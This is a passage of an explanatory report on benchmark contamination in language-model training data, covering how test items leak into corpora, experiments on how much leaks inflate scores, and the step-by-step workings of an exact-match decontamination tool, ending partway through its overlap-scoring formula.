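# Checking training data for benchmark items: how exact-match decontamination works, what it costs, and what it misses

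## Why test questions in the training data inflate scores

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a model can do. Benchmark decontamination means searching the training documents for those questions, then removing them from the documents or leaving them out of the score. Developers do this because a model trained on a question and its answer may give the right answer from memory and still fail on other questions of the same kind.

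A benchmark item is a single question with its answer and, in reading tests, the passage it refers to. MMLU, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice items. Benchmark results matter well outside research labs. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a long slump in AI funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark on which AI methods did no better than simple statistics, and the field's revival to a 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs.

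### What a score stands for

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reduces benchmarking to one trick, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. The test items are a sample of the questions people want a model to answer. If they fairly represent some kind of question, and the model has seen none of them, the share it gets right estimates the share it would get right on unseen questions of that kind. For 1,000 items and an accuracy of 60%, the sampling error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points.

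When a test item appears in the training data, a model may answer it correctly from ability or from memory. The score counts both the same way, so it is no longer reliable evidence of ability. Developers who trained on small, curated datasets could keep the training and test data separate. Language models train on crawls of the web, so whoever runs the test usually does not know what the model has already seen. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed better than a stronger one.

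In this report, contamination means the presence of benchmark items, or equivalent content, in a model's training data. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, define it as evaluation data in pre-training corpora, but add that it can also occur in later training. By June 2024, their public database held 566 reports, and MMLU was among the benchmarks listed. Other writers call the same thing leakage or, as in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), train-test overlap.

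Contamination means that benchmark items appear in the training data, but a developer can also prepare a model for a test by training on many questions in the same style without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. They do not regard it as malpractice, although they show that it also distorts comparisons between models. A search for benchmark items is not designed to detect this kind of training and will not find it.

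### The stages of training

Developers measure training text in tokens, the units of text a model processes, each about four characters of English. Training has three stages. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens of general text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Midtraining continues on a smaller, higher-quality mix with more mathematics, code and long documents. Post-training uses examples of instructions with good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal makes successful behavior more likely.

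Three families of models with published data give an idea of the sizes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for Olmo 3 and for a smaller model, SmolLM3.

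| Model | Pre-training | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion tokens | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (instruction examples only) |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |

A benchmark of 1,000 items at 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, which is less than one part in a hundred million of the largest corpus in the table, so nobody will find it by reading samples. Items can enter at any stage of training, but late entry probably does more harm because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their own checks on midtraining for this reason.

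### How benchmark items get in

The most direct way for test questions to enter training data is through a web page that quotes them. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes an educational quiz website that carried a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. A public web dataset called DCLM included the site, and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on DCLM. *Gaperon* found exact copies of 24% of all MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% in the original OLMo's. These figures are rough estimates, because a stock question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can match by accident, and the search misses copies with different formatting.

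Part of the increase may come from the filters that developers use to select good web text. The Gaperon team mixed 35 benchmark items into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality filters. The DCLM filter, whose training examples include instruction data and popular explanations, placed every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that top 5% keeps all of these items but only a twentieth of the documents, so the items' share of the data rises about twentyfold. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because exam questions with worked answers resemble good training text.

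Another source on the web is GitHub, where some repositories store benchmark problems beside their official solutions (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?*). Some benchmarks also began as web text. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, takes many of its passages from the how-to site WikiHow. For 19% of those, the Gaperon team found the last sentence of the prompt together with its correct continuation in OLMo 2's data.

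Public training datasets can add many benchmark items at once. Flan, a popular collection of instruction examples, consists of older benchmarks inserted into templates. When Ettinger and colleagues checked their midtraining sources, they found benchmark fields copied exactly with template text between them, and in many cases a complete validation or test split. The validation split is the part of a benchmark set aside for decisions during development, but developers often report scores on it when the test answers are secret, as with the reading benchmark DROP. A developer who downloads Flan to improve question answering can therefore end up training a model on the same questions used to evaluate it.

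Test questions can also enter the training set through synthetic data, which is text written by another model, when the prompts start from benchmark problems. *K2-Horizon* lists this route alongside public datasets and web pages that quote test questions, and about 10 trillion of the project's pre-training tokens are synthetic. To lower the risk, the K2 Team took mathematics problems only from the training split when a dataset had one. Some developers may also add test questions on purpose, a possibility that *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists among its mechanisms.

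### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Let c be the share of a benchmark's items that occur in the training data. Let a be the model's accuracy on the items it has not seen, and m its accuracy on those it has. The unseen items make up the remaining share, 1 − c, so

observed score = (1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of them in the training data, and a model correctly answers 60% of unseen items and 95% of seen ones. It gets 540 of the 900 unseen items and 95 of the 100 seen items right, for a total of 635, or 63.5%. If none of the items had been in the training data, it would have scored 60%.

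The formula can also be written as a + c(m − a), where the second term is the inflation. It depends on both the share of items seen, c, and the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen items, m − a. A model that already answers 90% of unseen items correctly can gain little from memory. If it has seen the same 100 items and gets the same 95% of them right, its score rises by only half a point. If exposure did not help at all, m would equal a and the inflation would be zero. In experiments, this happens on some benchmarks. Making a benchmark longer reduces the sampling error but not the inflation, as long as the same share of items has leaked.

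Here c is the share of a benchmark's items that appear in the training data, which can be much larger than the share of training documents that contain them. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, reports overlaps in 243 of about 62 million documents, or four in a million, and calls the rate negligible for a corpus of that size. Those documents matched 322 items from MMLU. If these are distinct items from the 14,042 in the test set, c for MMLU is about 2.3%, which would add 0.8 points to the score at the example's 35-point gap.

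This assumes that the seen items are about as hard as the rest. If they are easier, part of the gap between m and a comes from the difference in difficulty, not from memory.

### Why a few points matter

Hardt argues that the order of models on a benchmark matters more than their scores. In the years when ImageNet dominated, rankings carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies did not. If every model were equally contaminated, the order might stay roughly the same, but some developers' data contains far more of a benchmark than others', and leads are often tiny. If a model scores 35 points higher on contaminated items than on clean ones, five contaminated items in a thousand raise its overall score by 0.175 points, enough to overturn a lead of 0.15 points.

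*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four public base models (models before post-training) on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it has answered a question. Some models then wrote out other items from the same test set, with answers, even though those items were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The paper then recomputes each model's average with every leaked item marked wrong. MiMo-V2.5-Base drops from 80.01 to 75.03 and Hy3-preview-Base from 79.86 to 78.55, which puts Hy3 ahead of MiMo. ERNIE falls from 85.17, the highest of the four averages, to 68.55, the lowest.

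Marking leaked items wrong is a harsh rule, since a model might have solved some of them unaided. In the worked example above, it would give a score of 54%, well below the 60% the model would have scored without the leak. So the new averages understate what the models can do on the leaked items, and the new ranking may not be right. But the old ranking isn't reliable either, because nobody can tell how much of ERNIE's lead came from recall.

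Competition also gives developers less reason to remove test questions from their training data. The Gaperon team said it did not decontaminate its data because its models would be compared with others whose developers had made no extensive effort to decontaminate theirs.

Contamination also misleads developers, perhaps more seriously, because they use the same benchmarks to choose their training data and to pick checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training. The K2 Team chose among three candidate data mixes by their predicted average on 13 benchmarks. For its 32-billion-parameter model the predictions were 57.4, 56.7 and 55.1, so differences of a point or two decided what went into a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If one ingredient contains benchmark items, every mix with more of it looks better than it is. Developers can't detect this from the training run. *Evaluation Blindness*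 (2026) points out that training error falls and benchmark accuracy rises just as they would with a real gain. Decontaminating partway through development has the opposite effect and makes later mixes' gains look smaller than they are. Olmo 3's fifth midtraining mix averaged 53.1 on the developers' own suite, against 50.7 for the third, but they had decontaminated only the fifth, and they think the comparison understates the improvement.

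Contamination can also mislead researchers about whether a training method works. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, improved the Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word. They then repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved performance, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, so the difference in results may not be due to contamination alone, but the word-for-word completions are harder to explain without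 it.

### The two remedies and their vocabulary

Most checks look for shared runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "What is the capital of France" contains two 5-grams, "What is the capital of" and "is the capital of France". An exact-match check first normalises the text, removing trivial differences such as capital letters and extra spaces, and then searches for identical character strings or n-grams in a training document and a benchmark item. The benchmark items it searches for form the reference set. In *FLUX* the reference set covers nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and the K2 Team scanned for 208 benchmarks. The check doesn't search for items from benchmarks outside the reference set, so scores on those benchmarks can still be inflated.

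Once a check has found overlaps, a developer can delete the matching text from the training data. Doing this after training means training the model again. The developer can instead leave the data alone and compute the score without the flagged items. The remaining items are the clean subset, and the estimated performance gain is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset. In the worked example, the model scores 60% on a clean subset of 900 items, and the estimated gain is 3.5 points.

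*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies both remedies to test whether a method of selecting training text beats random selection. Rescoring without the 163 items that shared a 13-gram with one corpus changed the method's advantage from 2.05 to 2.10 points for one model size and from 2.86 to 2.88 for another, so those items cannot explain the advantage. An exact-match check supports conclusions only about copies it can find. It misses training examples that match a benchmark item in content but not in wording, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

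## How much contamination raises scores in experiments

Contamination inflates a benchmark score by an amount that depends on the share of items the model has seen and how much seeing them raises its accuracy on those items. A search of the training data can estimate the share. To measure the gain in accuracy, researchers deliberately add some benchmark questions to the training data, keep other questions from the same benchmarks out, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. In these experiments, the gain ranges from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

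The early experiments used small models or added the questions after pre-training. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Magar and Schwartz (2022) used models of 110 and 345 million parameters and found that exposure late in training inflated scores more than early exposure. Jiang and colleagues (2024) used models of up to 774 million parameters and found that the gain rose and then fell as they added copies. Most of these researchers did not first search their training data for existing copies, so they had no clean baseline. When Kocyigit and colleagues searched their own data, they found about 10% of their test examples in it.

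### Copies, model size and training length

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They removed near-duplicates, so that one question could not give away the answer to another, and held back 10,000 questions. They inserted each of the rest 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random points in the training text. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio known as the Chinchilla rule.

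| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the two largest. From this the researchers infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. In preliminary runs, single copies often changed scores by one or two points, about the size of the measurement error. One copy of 10,000 questions is only about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

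They also varied model size and training length separately. With 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies of the benchmark added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. When they trained the smaller model for longer, the effect of 12 copies shrank from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length to nothing measurable at 15 times. *The Contamination Paradox* explains both trends by the number of parameters and the benchmark's share of all training tokens. A larger model can store more, and memorising the benchmark reduces the training error more when the benchmark makes up a larger share of the text.

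Larger models show the same pattern. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained one model of each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with test items added, each between 1 and 256 times. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one, but it memorised less when the training text grew from 100 to 500 billion tokens. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

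In translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, contamination raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 9 for a 1-billion-parameter one. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 40 tokens per parameter for the larger model and 325 for the smaller, so some of the difference may come from training length relative to size. Training on test examples can also improve translation in general, so the researchers tested the models on unseen test sets from the following year. The improvement there was up to 26 points smaller.

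The gain also depends on how hard the leaked items are. Using the larger Hubble pair, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that a leak changes nothing on items the model would have answered correctly anyway, but turns wrong answers into right ones on hard items.

### How later training erases the gain

A model can lose what it memorised if training continues on other text. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model all its test questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. After another 2.5 billion tokens, it was still more accurate on those questions than on unseen ones. After 12.5 billion, the difference had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. The later text had to be new. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the leaked questions,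 measured by prediction error, stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a public 7-billion-parameter model, starting partway through its pre-training. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A 1-billion-parameter version lost its gain at the same rate once the researchers scaled the number of tokens to the size of the model, so a model with six times the parameters needed about six times the text to lose the same share.

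Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, each step leaves a fraction 1 − γλ of any earlier update, so roughly e^(−γλT) of it remains after T steps. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so the researchers use the formula as a cautious estimate for training runs that were too expensive to repeat. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the first 10%. Leaks in the rest of the data could still affect their scores.

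*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a replication, gives some reason for caution about concluding that models completely forget contaminated questions. After the same relative amount of further training, questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage. So did the questions with the fewest copies, but not those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with, which could also explain part of the result at 144 copies.

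Early exposure had the smallest effect in all these experiments, but the timing that had the largest effect varied. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest final effect when copies were spread evenly through training. Wei and colleagues found it when copies appeared in the last quarter, and their final model showed no memorization of copies from the first quarter. The difference matters less for web text, because developers usually shuffle their pre-training data, which spreads the copies out.

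### When the model has to write out a solution

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones. Many newer benchmarks require a full written solution, which is harder to reproduce from memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied contamination with one such benchmark, MATH, which contains competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000-problem test set.

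Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies is a very large amount, about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so they had memorized the solutions without learning mathematics they could use on other problems.

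A model with a low score may still remember leaked items. After a single copy was leaked, most models predicted the reference solutions better than a fitted curve projects for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That projection extrapolates a long way from small models, but the comparison suggests that a leak can make solutions easier to predict well before it changes the score.

Length matters because a model that recites a solution has to get each token right in turn. If its chance of continuing correctly were 99% at every token, it would finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In practice the model becomes surer as it gets further into a memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the prediction error at token t as

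error(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α),

where E is the level that the error never falls below, A sets its initial size and α sets how fast it declines. If E is above zero, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is above 1, the errors shrink so fast that their total stays finite, and the model has a fixed chance of completing even a very long solution. The researchers found this last pattern in heavily contaminated models.

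Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of clean models. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. None of these models could solve the problems without contamination. A stronger model might deviate from the memorised text and still work out the answer, so its score would probably fall less.

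More training on fresh text weakened the effect here too. But extra text made predictions of the test solutions worse only above 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model, and above just one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the advantage more readily, which fits poorly with the slower forgetting in the larger OLMo model. The 93-million-parameter model may have memorised more from a few copies and so had more to lose.

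Finetuning on MATH's training set improved predictions of the test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies of them, but worsened predictions for models trained on more. On altered problems that none of the models had been trained on, finetuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test answers, and a developer who looked only at the benchmark could conclude that the finetuning had failed.

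### Whether the copy includes the answer, and in what format

A training document can overlap with a test item without giving away the answer. Kocyigit and colleagues tested this by inserting only the original sentences, or only their translations, into the training data. The effect on scores was small and inconsistent, and it barely differed between the contaminated test sets and the clean ones. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a leak as contamination only if it provides a signal about the correct answer. Bordt and colleagues found many passages from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, in ordinary web text, but a passage is the same whichever answer is right.

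A leaked answer can also fail to raise scores if the test presents the item differently. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model fills a blank with one of two options, into training data as multiple-choice questions. They then tested the model on complete sentences with the blank filled in, and it did worse the more copies it had seen. In another run they inserted paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models' accuracy on the originals was no better than chance. Finetuning larger models on reworded items can have a much stronger effect. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of up to 22 points in their experiments on soft contamination.

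### Olmo 3 with and without decontamination

Experiments that plant benchmark questions in training data show how contamination can affect scores, but the researchers choose the number of copies. Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of leaks already in real data. They ran Olmo 3's midtraining twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the decontaminated mix and once with the same data before decontamination.

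Scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading tests, and on Minerva, a mathematics test, fell substantially when the team removed the contamination. Other benchmarks had also leaked into the training data, but this did not raise their scores. The model scored close to zero on LeetCode programming problems with or without contamination, presumably because they were too hard for it even after some exposure. On an easier multiple-choice version of SQuAD, it already scored near the maximum without contamination, so there was little room for improvement.

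Surprisingly, the model scored better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on the clean version of the data, even though the original data contained the whole benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues refer to an explanation from Marin, an open project that had seen something similar in its 32-billion-parameter model. Marin's midtraining data accidentally included a file of GSM8K test items because training used a copy of the dataset made before the developers changed their code to drop the file. Marin's model scored 54.7% on the standard version of the test, about 22 points below the weakest model the developers compared it with.

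GSM8K's original solutions contain calculator notes in double angle brackets, but the leaked copies did not. The standard test prompt includes some solved examples with these notes. According to Marin, the model had learned the plain versions so well that it assigned a very low probability to text with the notes, and its answers suffered. Performance looked much more reasonable when the developers used prompts in the same plain format as the leaked copies. They then repeated the midtraining with other mathematics data, and the score rose to 69.1%. But they had also changed how they shuffled the data, so removing the leak may account for only part of the increase.

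The comparison of prompts is good evidence for the format explanation in Marin's case, and the WinoGrande experiment supports it. The explanation is less certain for Olmo 3, whose developers use an evaluation suite called OLMES. Marin's leaked copies had OLMES formatting, and if Olmo 3's did too, there should have been no mismatch.

Less memorisation may also not be the only reason that scores fell. The Olmo team removed matches with every part of a benchmark, including the training split published for practice, because some of the team's own tests used items from that split. For DROP alone, this removed more than 60,000 training examples. A model trained without those examples may do worse because it hasn't memorised the test items, or because it has had less practice at that kind of question. Ettinger and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the two, so the lower DROP score is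 not a clean measure of memorisation.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes how to tell the effect of practice from that of memorised wording by comparing a model's scores on the original test and a paraphrase of it. Practice should raise both scores, while memorised wording should mainly raise the original score. Models finetuned on the test set scored an average of 0.187 higher on the original than on the paraphrase, after correcting for the difference seen in a clean model. For models finetuned only on the training split, the difference was −0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Ettinger and colleagues could have separated the two effects more directly with a third run that removed the test items but kept the training split.

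### Do large corpora protect themselves?

The lay summary of *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* concludes that large training datasets provide "natural protection" against accidental contamination. If that were generally true, developers could skip checking for it. The argument is strongest for small models with very long training. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times the Chinchilla length. In the experiments on a much smaller model, 12 copies of a question no longer affected scores when training reached 15 times the Chinchilla length. A stray copy of a test question early in a run as long as Olmo 3's probably has no measurable effect.

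The protection weakens as models grow. If Llama 3 405B trained on the 15 trillion tokens reported for the Llama 3 models, it had about 37 tokens per parameter, less than twice the Chinchilla length. At that ratio, even a few copies of benchmark items raised scores in the experiments, although nobody has run them on a model that large. Bordt and colleagues cite an estimate by Llama 3's developers that contamination may have added up to 14 points on HellaSwag, though such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a match.

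Extra training text dilutes a leak only if it doesn't bring more copies of the same questions, and a larger crawl of the web is likely to contain more pages that quote a popular benchmark. Filters that favour exam-like text can raise the benchmark's share further. The public base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could still write out complete test items with their answers, so at least some leaks in real training data still affect the model at the end of training.

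The argument hardly applies to the later stages of training, which use far less text. The same set of test questions would make up nearly 60 times as large a share of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix as of its pre-training data, and the model would have much less training left in which to forget them. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model finetuned on 15,000 clean examples. On one of them, Minerva, it scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a version finetuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

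Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's items leaked once into pre-training, and each exposure adds 3 points of accuracy on those items. The overall score rises by 0.3 points, well below the sampling error of 1.5 points for a test of 1,000 items. If the whole benchmark enters late in training and the gain is the 17 points that OLMo-7B showed immediately after exposure, the overall score rises by 17 points. A developer who can run only one check should therefore search the midtraining and post-training data, which are also much smaller and take less compute to search.

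## How an exact-match check runs, step by step

An exact-match check follows the same basic procedure for data from any stage of training. While building Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI wrote *decon*, an open-source program that runs these checks. Its repository page gives an example from a 30-gigabyte web dataset. The benchmark question, about a lens with one flat side, begins "the plane face of plano convex lens of focal length 20 cm is silvered" and asks what type of mirror this makes and what its focal length is. The correct answer is a concave mirror with a focal length of 10 cm. One training document contains the whole question, in the middle of a string of other physics problems.

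Ettinger and colleagues define the task as deciding whether a piece of training text derives directly from a benchmark item. Shared words alone don't establish this, because two texts can share a phrase by chance or because both draw on the same source, such as an encyclopedia article. Many of decon's rules exist to separate these cases from real copies.

### Preparing the benchmark items

A developer first chooses which benchmarks and splits to search for. The Olmo team included every split, but Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, a report on a corpus of machine-translated web text, indexed only each benchmark's test split, or its validation split if it had no test split. The developers of *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pre-training dataset, also removed from their search list every n-gram that a benchmark's test and training splits share. This keeps the check from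 flagging legitimate practice questions and stock phrases, but the check can no longer find a test question that closely repeats a training question.

decon stores each item as a record with separate fields for the question, the answer and the passage. Only the question is compulsory. For multiple-choice benchmarks, *Evaluation Dataset Management*, the tool's guide to preparing these records, recommends a separate entry for each option, right or wrong. That explains why the ready-made reference set has 63,432 entries for MMLU, which is four for each of 15,858 questions: the 14,042 in the test set and 1,816 in two smaller splits. GSM8K has 8,792 entries, which are its 1,319 test problems and 7,473 training problems. The only other benchmark in the ready-made set is AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, so a developer who runs decon without adding records searches for just three benchmarks.

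Developers also have to decide what to do with instructions that surround a question, such as a request to answer with a single letter. *MiST* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, describes a reference set that includes these instruction templates. Its check flags any training example that shares even one 13-gram with this set, so it could flag an example that has the same long instruction but a different question. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers removed text that recurs throughout a training dataset before comparing its prompts with benchmark questions.

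### Normalising both sides

The program must normalise the benchmark items and the training documents in the same way, or the normalisation itself will create differences between them.

Changing everything to lower case is the safest step. It lets a heading match ordinary text and loses little, although "CO" (carbon monoxide) and "Co" (cobalt) become the same word. Removing punctuation is also common. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, counted lower-case words with the punctuation removed. *MiST* kept only letters and digits.

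Removing punctuation helps match mathematics written in different formats, but it can also erase meaningful differences. One MMLU question in decon's guide writes the square root of 2 as "sqrt(2)". A web page in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, would write it as "\sqrt{2}". If the program replaces punctuation with spaces, both become "sqrt 2". A page that uses the symbol √ still won't match. The same step makes 3 and −3 identical and removes much of what distinguishes one line of code from another.

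Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several characters that look alike or mean the same thing. *MixtureVitae* merges many of these variants with a standard conversion called NFKC, which helps when one copy of a question contains unusual characters from a PDF. But NFKC also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10² becomes 102 and won't match a page that writes the same number as 10^2.

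Some developers also remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". *MixtureVitae* did this to focus the n-grams on content. A copy that adds or drops an article can then still match, but short questions lose much of their text. Without stop words, the lens question shrinks from 28 words to 16 and from sixteen 13-grams to four. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013), a paper on finding copies of confidential documents, reports that removing stop words usually made detection less accurate in preliminary tests. The paper tested an older method on a different task, but short benchmark questions have even less text to lose.

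Specialised text may need its own rules. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which presents a model that proves theorems, checks problems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It removes the comments and the proof, and replaces the theorem's name with a neutral one, because renaming a theorem doesn't change the problem.

### From n-grams to an index

After normalisation, the program cuts each item into overlapping n-grams. *Contamination Detection*, a version of decon for Python, lists a setting of five tokens per n-gram. For readability, the lens example treats every word as one token. The first 5-gram is "the plane face of plano" and the second is "plane face of plano convex". A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so the 28-word question has 24 of them, all different.

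The program then converts each n-gram to a number with a hash function. The same text always gives the same number, and different texts almost never share one. These fixed-size numbers take less memory than text and are faster to compare. decon uses 64-bit hashes, which have about 18 billion billion possible values. With ten million n-grams in the reference set, an n-gram that isn't in the set would match by accident about once in two trillion lookups. One accidental match would hardly affect a score that depends on many n-grams.

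The hashes go into an inverted index, which maps each n-gram's hash to the benchmark items that contain the n-gram. Looking up "length 20 cm is silvered" returns the lens question. The program indexes the benchmarks rather than the training data because the benchmarks are small enough to fit in memory. It can then read through the training documents once, looking up their n-grams as it goes.

decon splits the index into two tables. The first converts a hash into a shorter identification number, and the second lists the items for that number. Nearly all n-grams in training data occur in no benchmark, so most lookups end at the first table. Ettinger and colleagues found this arrangement faster than a single table.

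### Sampling and extending a hit

To save time, decon starts by looking up only a sample of the n-grams in a training document, taken at regular intervals. Suppose it looks up the 5-gram that starts at every tenth word. The excerpt on the repository page starts 21 words before the lens question, so the lookups at words 1, 11 and 21 find nothing. The 5-gram at word 31, "length 20 cm is silvered", matches the lens question.

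Sampling always finds an exact copy that contains at least as many n-grams as the interval has words. With 5-grams and an interval of ten words, that covers any copied run of 14 words or more. The program can miss shorter questions because they can fall between two samples. The Olmo 3 appendix uses the example "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?", which has seven words and therefore three 5-grams. At an interval of ten, the program would find a copy about three times in ten. A shorter interval catches more of these questions but needs more lookups.

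After a hit, decon moves outward one token at a time in both directions and looks up each n-gram. In the lens example, it finds nine more matches to the left and 14 to the right, so all 24 n-grams match, including the original hit. The next 5-gram to the right, "its focal length is a", extends into the answer options and does not match.

A copy may contain small edits, so the program continues past a mismatch and drops a benchmark item only after 11 misses. If the copy had "kind of mirror" where the benchmark has "type of mirror", the five 5-grams containing the changed word would not match, and the matches would then resume. Several items may share the n-gram that produced the first hit, so decon keeps a list of candidates and counts the matches for each one separately.

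Some n-grams occur in so many benchmark items that matching one is only weak evidence of contamination. "Which of the following is" would be a typical example. When decon samples one of these, it continues token by token and extends the match only if it reaches a less common n-gram that is also in the index.

Other developers deal with stock phrases by exempting them. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-grams that the developers tried not to remove, including the answer scheme "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". Idahl and colleagues count a matched n-gram as a sign of contamination only if it occurs fewer than ten times in the corpus. That rule removes many false alarms, but it could also exempt benchmark questions that appear ten or more times in the corpus, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. decon avoids this problem by measuring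 how common an n-gram is in the benchmarks rather than in the training data.

### Scoring the overlap

For each candidate item, decon calculates what share of the question's n-grams it found, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones. The overlap is

O = (sum of the weights of the n-grams found) / (sum of the weights of all the question's n-grams).

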